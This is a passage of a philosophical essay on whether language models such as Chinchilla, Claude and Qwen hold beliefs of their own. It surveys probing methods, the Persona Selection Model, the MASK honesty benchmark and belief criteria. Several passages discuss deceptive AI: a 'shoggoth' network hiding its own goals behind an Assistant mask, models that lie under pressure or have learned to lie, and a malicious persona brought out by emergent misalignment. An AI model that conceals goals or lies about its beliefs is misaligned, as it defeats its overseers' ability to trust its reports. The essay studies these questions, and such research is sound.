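If Chinchilla has no view of its own, no probe can find one. The model would represent the reviewer's opinion of the film and Alice's opinion of the review, but neither opinion would be Chinchilla's.

There is good evidence that predictors represent many people's beliefs, but the argument holds only if these are the only beliefs in the network. If the network also represents how things really are, that representation is the natural candidate for its own view.

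### Forecasts and reports

One commenter on the DeepMind researchers' work defended the stronger claim, arguing that a search inside Chinchilla can only find simulated people (or groups of people, such as the editors of an encyclopedia article) because its developers trained it only to predict text that people wrote. In the commenter's view, the closest thing to knowledge in the network would be a kind of average of human opinion, which the network adjusts to suit the author whose text it is predicting.

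Another commenter replied with a story in which a mother bakes cookies and her children all say they want the ones in the kitchen, but their father has already eaten them. A model that continued the story from the children's average opinion would have them find cookies. To get it right, the model has to track what is in the kitchen as well as what the children believe. One could answer that the model is only tracking the narrator's opinion, the same difficulty that the observer raised in Noor's story. The commenter thought it simpler for a network to keep one account of reality and treat each story as a small departure from it.

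The point is clearer in a case without a narrator. Suppose nine in ten newspaper forecasts say that a building project will finish on time, but only three in ten projects do, and later articles report the result. A model that used the forecasters' 90% as the chance of an on-time report would have an average loss of 2.37 bits per report, compared with 0.88 bits for a model that used the real rate of 30%. Training therefore rewards a network for representing what happens to building projects separately from what people expect to happen. We can still call the 30% the opinion of reporters who write after the event, so the example doesn't establish that the network has its own view. But it does show that prediction requires more than averaging everyone's opinions.

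Burns goes further, expecting a strong enough predictor to represent what is true even on questions too hard for any human author. The first commenter agreed that a large network could work out facts no person has written down if they help with prediction, but doubted whether it would store them in a recognisably different way from, say, vampire lore. The rule that vampires have no reflection predicts vampire stories about as well as optics predicts other texts. So the network may well represent the truth without anything to distinguish that representation from its others.

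### States that answer to text

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that a state can represent the world accurately without being a belief. The paper grants that a model's internal states represent the world, a claim that Goldstein and Levinstein defend in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* by going through the main philosophical theories of representation. But it argues that a belief is at fault if it is false. If I believe that I'm the head chef at a French restaurant and I'm not, something is wrong with my belief, whereas nothing is wrong if I only imagine it. A state inside a text predictor is at fault only when it makes the predictions worse, so a false but simple picture of the world would not be at fault if it predicted the text best. On this view, a model that has only learned to predict text has no beliefs.

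Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reject a similar inference because a training objective doesn't determine how a network meets it. Evolution selects for reproduction, yet people track the truth about many things because doing so helps them survive and reproduce.

The two positions are closer than they look. Hofweber and colleagues accept that a predictor may track the truth as a means to prediction, and deny only that this turns its states into beliefs. They suggest that training on text chosen because it is true could give a model beliefs, while training on text that merely happens to be true would not. If two developers trained identical networks on the same text, one because it was true and the other because it was cheap, only the first network could have beliefs on this view. No probe could tell the networks apart, because their activations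 would be the same and they would differ only in why their training text was chosen. A probe could still find which claims the network represents as true, which is most of what people who build probes want to know.

Hofweber and colleagues also think that later training can supply what training on prediction lacks. If human raters reward truthful answers, the training may select internal states because they help make answers truthful. Hofweber and colleagues concede that raters can only reward what they themselves believe to be true, so the training may instead select states that reflect the raters' opinion.

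This limits what we can learn from the experiment with Alice, because Chinchilla had no such training. One of the DeepMind researchers agreed that this was a significant limitation. The team had originally planned to study how coherent beliefs develop as developers turn a model into an agent, but they ran into the problems with CCS first. The researcher still expected to find simulated knowledge in models with that further training.

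### The assistant as the believer

The claim that nothing in training marks one view as special is plausible for the prediction stage, where the loss is computed the same way for every author. It is much less plausible for the next stage, which singles out one speaker among millions. Developers train the text predictor further on dialogues between a user and an assistant until the assistant's replies are helpful and accurate.

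According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a network learns to simulate many characters while learning to predict text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs to the network but sensible to attribute them to its characters. In one of their examples, a version of Claude with no assistant training continues a story in which Linda asks David for a reference without knowing that he wants the same job. Linda and David have beliefs in the ordinary way that characters do. On this account the Assistant does too, so there is a view to find and it is the Assistant's.

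One of their experiments suggests that the Assistant also influences text outside its own turns. The user's message offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a dice problem if a coin landed heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it landed tails, then broke off just before the result. Completing the user's sentence, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 variants it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, whereas the same model before assistant training put the chances at around 50% each. However, this is evidence about preferences, and factual beliefs might not affect the user's text in the same way.

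I think the best reply to the no-own-view argument is in the same work, although Marks and colleagues introduce it for another purpose. Suppose a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may believe it too, in which case every physicist in the novel will also get it wrong. Marks and colleagues explain some of the odd mistakes of AI assistants in the second way. When an assistant miscounts the letter R in "strawberry", the network probably doesn't know the answer, so no character it writes can know it either. If so, all of a network's well-informed characters draw on something that belongs to no single character, and it is reasonable to call that the network's own view.

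How much else the network might have is disputed. Marks and colleagues set out a range of possibilities:

- On the "shoggoth" picture, named after a fictional monster, the network is an agent with its own goals that plays the Assistant as a mask. It could then hold views that it never gives to the Assistant.
- On the "router" picture, the network has only a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play.
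- On the "operating system" picture, the network runs the simulation and has no goals, and anything that looks like an agent is a character.

They don't think the current evidence settles the question. They note, as evidence against the first picture, that Claude Opus 4.6 behaves much like a plain text predictor outside the chat format. When they gave it only the words "Please write me a poem about cats", it treated the words as part of a computer file and completed the file.

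Training may also produce more than one assistant. The commenter who thought Chinchilla contained only simulated people expected a trained chatbot to contain a narrow range of helpful characters and perhaps a second range of their malicious opposites. A researcher probing for "the Assistant's beliefs" would then have to specify which character they meant.

### One network, many conversations

The argument also assumes that the network is what would have the view. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers instead attributes a chatbot's "quasi-beliefs" (a term that leaves open whether they are real beliefs) to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report three reasons for not choosing the model itself: it is an abstract function, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently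 from one context to the next. Hardware is no better a candidate, because several servers may handle one conversation and one chip may handle many.

Beckmann and Butlin defend a similar view, on which the believer is a virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs on a single conversation. But they also take seriously two candidates based on personas, meaning stable profiles of beliefs, values and traits. One is the stretch of a conversation during which a single persona is active. The other is the machinery in a model that produces a given persona, in whichever conversation it appears. The Assistant is their clearest example of a persona, and the malicious character that emergent misalignment brings out is another. Darwin isn't one, because playing Darwin leaves the model's truth representations largely intact.

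The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all of these candidates. Birch thinks little besides the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next, so the lasting character is an illusion. Keeling and Street (2026) argue against this view, and Beckmann and Butlin offer some evidence against it. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted into describing itself as conscious and asked ten times who it was. Each time it answered that it was a "ghost in the machine". They then edited the activations that the model had stored while writing its earlier replies, moving them about 15% along a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. After the edit, it called itself a language model in all ten answers. The transcript can't explain the difference because it hadn't changed. The result is clear, though the test was small and used only one model.

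How we interpret a probe depends on what we count as the believer. In the film-review experiment with 400 reviews, CCS uses 800 short texts, two for each review, and the network processes each text separately. If each run is a separate believer, the probe pools hundreds of believers and can find only what they have in common. Even the two halves of a contrast pair would be different believers, though they share the same text up to the final word.

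One can measure how much instances share. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 begin reasoning about the same case five separate times, then asked for several probability estimates after each beginning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences between the five beginnings. So when a question needs deliberation, "what does DeepSeek think?" may have no precise answer, even if "what does DeepSeek think, having reasoned like this?" does. Instances would probably agree on the capital of France, so the distinction would not matter there.

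Something similar may be true of personas. Beckmann and Butlin cite a direction, found by Gilg and colleagues, that is strongly active for tasks the model likes. In the model's usual persona, creative writing scores high and writing a phishing email scores low. In the malicious persona, the same direction is strongly active for phishing. Beckmann and Butlin also take the results of Lampinen and colleagues to show that truth directions follow the persona. I think that is too strong as a general claim. Emergent misalignment moved praise for the perpetrators of atrocities towards "true" but hardly affected false statements about ordinary facts. Two personas in one network may therefore disagree about dictators even if they agree about geography. The argument that the network has no view of its own would then be much stronger for dictators than for geography.

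### Six criteria and three candidates

When a probe returns a consistent set of answers, we need a way to tell whose they are. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for calling a representation a belief, all of them matters of degree. It should be accurate on questions whose answers we expect the model to have learned. It should be coherent across negation, paraphrase and combinations such as "A and B". It should be uniform, so that the same way of reading it works for cities and for numbers. And the model should use it to produce its output. Research on models' answers adds two more criteria, stability across neutral prompts and the power to predict many different decisions.

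Here is how three candidates fare: Alice's random opinion, the average opinion of informed authors, and the view of the Assistant.

| Criterion | Alice | Informed authors | The Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Ruled out | Passes | Passes |
| Coherence | Passes for negation | Passes, if an average of probabilities | Mostly passes |
| Uniformity | Ruled out | Passes | Unclear outside its own turn |
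| Use | Passes if the speaker copies her | Passes | Passes |
| Stability across neutral prompts | Ruled out | Passes | Passes |
| Predicting many decisions | Passes if the model always defers to her | Passes | Passes |

Accuracy rules out Alice's opinion only because a coin decided her verdicts; if she were usually right, her opinion would pass. Herrmann and Levinstein stress that many properties coincide with truth on any set of questions we can label, such as being true *and* easy to check online. A probe that tracks one of these properties can fail badly on other statements. They had shown this earlier with another team's probes, which had learned from statements without negations. The probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once some of the statements contained "not".

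A coherence test can rule out a feature that records the majority opinion of informed authors, but not one that records their average probability. Suppose one author accepts both P and Q, another accepts only P, and a third accepts only Q. A majority accepts P and a majority accepts Q, but only one in three accepts "P and Q". A feature that recorded the majority opinion would therefore be inconsistent, and a test on combined statements could detect this. A feature that recorded the average probability would give two thirds for P, two thirds for Q and one third for "P and Q", which is coherent, as any average of coherent probabilities is.

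Uniformity excludes Alice because a feature for agreeing with her exists only in prompts that mention her. The Assistant may also have trouble meeting this requirement. In another small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin tracked Qwen's activations along the Assistant direction through a conversation. They found that while Qwen was reading the user's messages, these activations hardly depended on which persona was writing the replies. They suggest that the model uses the direction to represent the user at those points. If beliefs work the same way, a probe applied to statements in the user's turn may not be reading the Assistant's view.

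The use criterion is good at excluding features that don't affect the model's output, such as a match between "positive" and "Banana". To test for use, researchers change the representation and check whether the model's behaviour gets worse in the expected way. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, pushing "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false should make a model recommend a newspaper for the rain. But if the speaker in a prompt copies Alice, her opinion helps determine the next word, so a representation of her opinion can also pass this test.

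How easily Alice's opinion counts as the network's own belief depends on the definition of belief. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, define a belief as whatever guides the response, whether or not the model holds it to be true. They asked models questions such as the capital of France and measured how often "Paris" and "New York" could be decoded from the activations while the model reasoned. For Gemma 3 27B, the median difference was 0.45 in favour of the right answer. It fell to 0.34 when the prompt mentioned that New York is a city, and to −0.35 when the prompt asserted that New York is the capital of France. Comparing these two prompts helps control for word matching, which the film-review experiment did not do. Amplifying one answer in the activations then steered the model's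 reply in 67% to 85% of cases. By this definition, New York counts as one of Gemma's beliefs about the capital of France, and Alice's verdict could count as a belief about the film. The definition suits a study of how models make decisions, but it does not help separate a network's view from a character's.

### Asking without pressure

In MASK, an honesty benchmark that Ren and colleagues published in 2025, a model first answers neutral questions about the same fact, and a belief is recorded only if the answers agree. The model is then given a reason to say something false, such as a job promoting a product, and its new answer counts as a lie if it contradicts the recorded belief. Smolin and Wilder point out that this method assumes models have beliefs that can be elicited.

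Removing the pressure also removes Alice, along with any other character whom only the prompt introduces. What remains is the Assistant's settled answer, which is probably the right thing to measure if the question is whether the Assistant lies. But a model that gave the same false answer to every neutral question would pass off the lie as its belief. Hofweber and colleagues admit the same weakness in their way of computing a degree of belief from answers,

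$$\text{cr}(p) = \frac{A}{A + D},$$

where $A$ is the total probability of replies that assent to $p$ and $D$ that of replies that dissent. If a model assents with probability 0.54, dissents with probability 0.06 and otherwise changes the subject, its degree of belief is 0.54/0.60 = 0.9. They say explicitly that this won't work for a model that has learned to lie. There is also the question of which prompts are neutral, since the plain and literal prompts for TruthfulQA both seem to be.

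### One number, sixteen questions

Smolin and Wilder tested the idea that beliefs should predict behaviour. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment gave the higher result. For each case they asked three questions about how likely something was and 13 that required a decision, such as whether to take a bet at given odds.

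They then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, the assumption is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z},$$

with $\beta_j$ positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Say the instruction is to test any patient whose chance of disease is above 20%. A model that follows it with $\beta_j = 2$ would say yes 88% of the time at $z = 0.4$ and about one time in six at $z = 0.1$.

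The most capable models fitted this well. The researchers could infer $z$ from the answers about likelihood and use it to predict the decisions, and the reverse also worked. Given two cases with different answers, the prediction ranked them correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the best models, asking for a probability recovered over 90% of this predictive performance. Weaker models were less predictable, and their decisions changed more when the researchers reworded the same problem as a bet.

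This is good evidence that strong models act as if they had beliefs, and it makes it hard to argue flatly that they have no view of their own. If the answers came only from a crowd of simulated authors, it would be surprising for one number to fit 16 answers. However, the experiments didn't include a character whose opinion differed from the model's. A model that faithfully played a mistaken doctor would presumably also give 16 answers that fit one number, and that number would be the doctor's belief. The test therefore shows that the answers reflect a single view, but not whether that view is the model's or a character's.

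### Knowledge that belongs to one agent

None of the six criteria rules out the average informed author. A well-trained assistant mostly says what informed people would say, so the two candidates give the same answers to almost any question we can check. For a network that has only learned to predict text, it is not clear what the difference between them would be, except in cases like Shanks's mistaken digits of π.

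The DeepMind researchers wanted anyone who proposes a method to show that it finds something specific to the knowledge of *this* agent, not just knowledge in general. The criteria of accuracy, coherence and uniformity can't show this, since any competent simulated person's beliefs meet them too. The researchers found it moderately plausible that models store their own knowledge in a distinctive way. They spent some time looking for a property that would identify it but didn't find one.

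Use comes closest, because it connects a representation to somebody's behaviour. Researchers could change what looks like the belief that water boils at 100°C and see whose behaviour changes. If only Alice's lines change, it was Alice's belief. If the Assistant starts recommending different cooking times, it was the Assistant's, and if every well-informed character makes the same mistake, it was something they all draw on. The steering experiments described so far didn't compare characters this way. Such a test could even detect the near-copy of the model that is wrong on a single point. The near-copy passes both of Burns's tests, but its mistake shouldn't affect what the Assistant does.

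It is hard to know what change to expect. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that true beliefs help both a model trying to inform people and one trying to deceive them, but that the two will behave quite differently. A change in the Assistant's answer therefore shows that it uses the representation, but inferring what it believes requires a further assumption about what it is trying to do.
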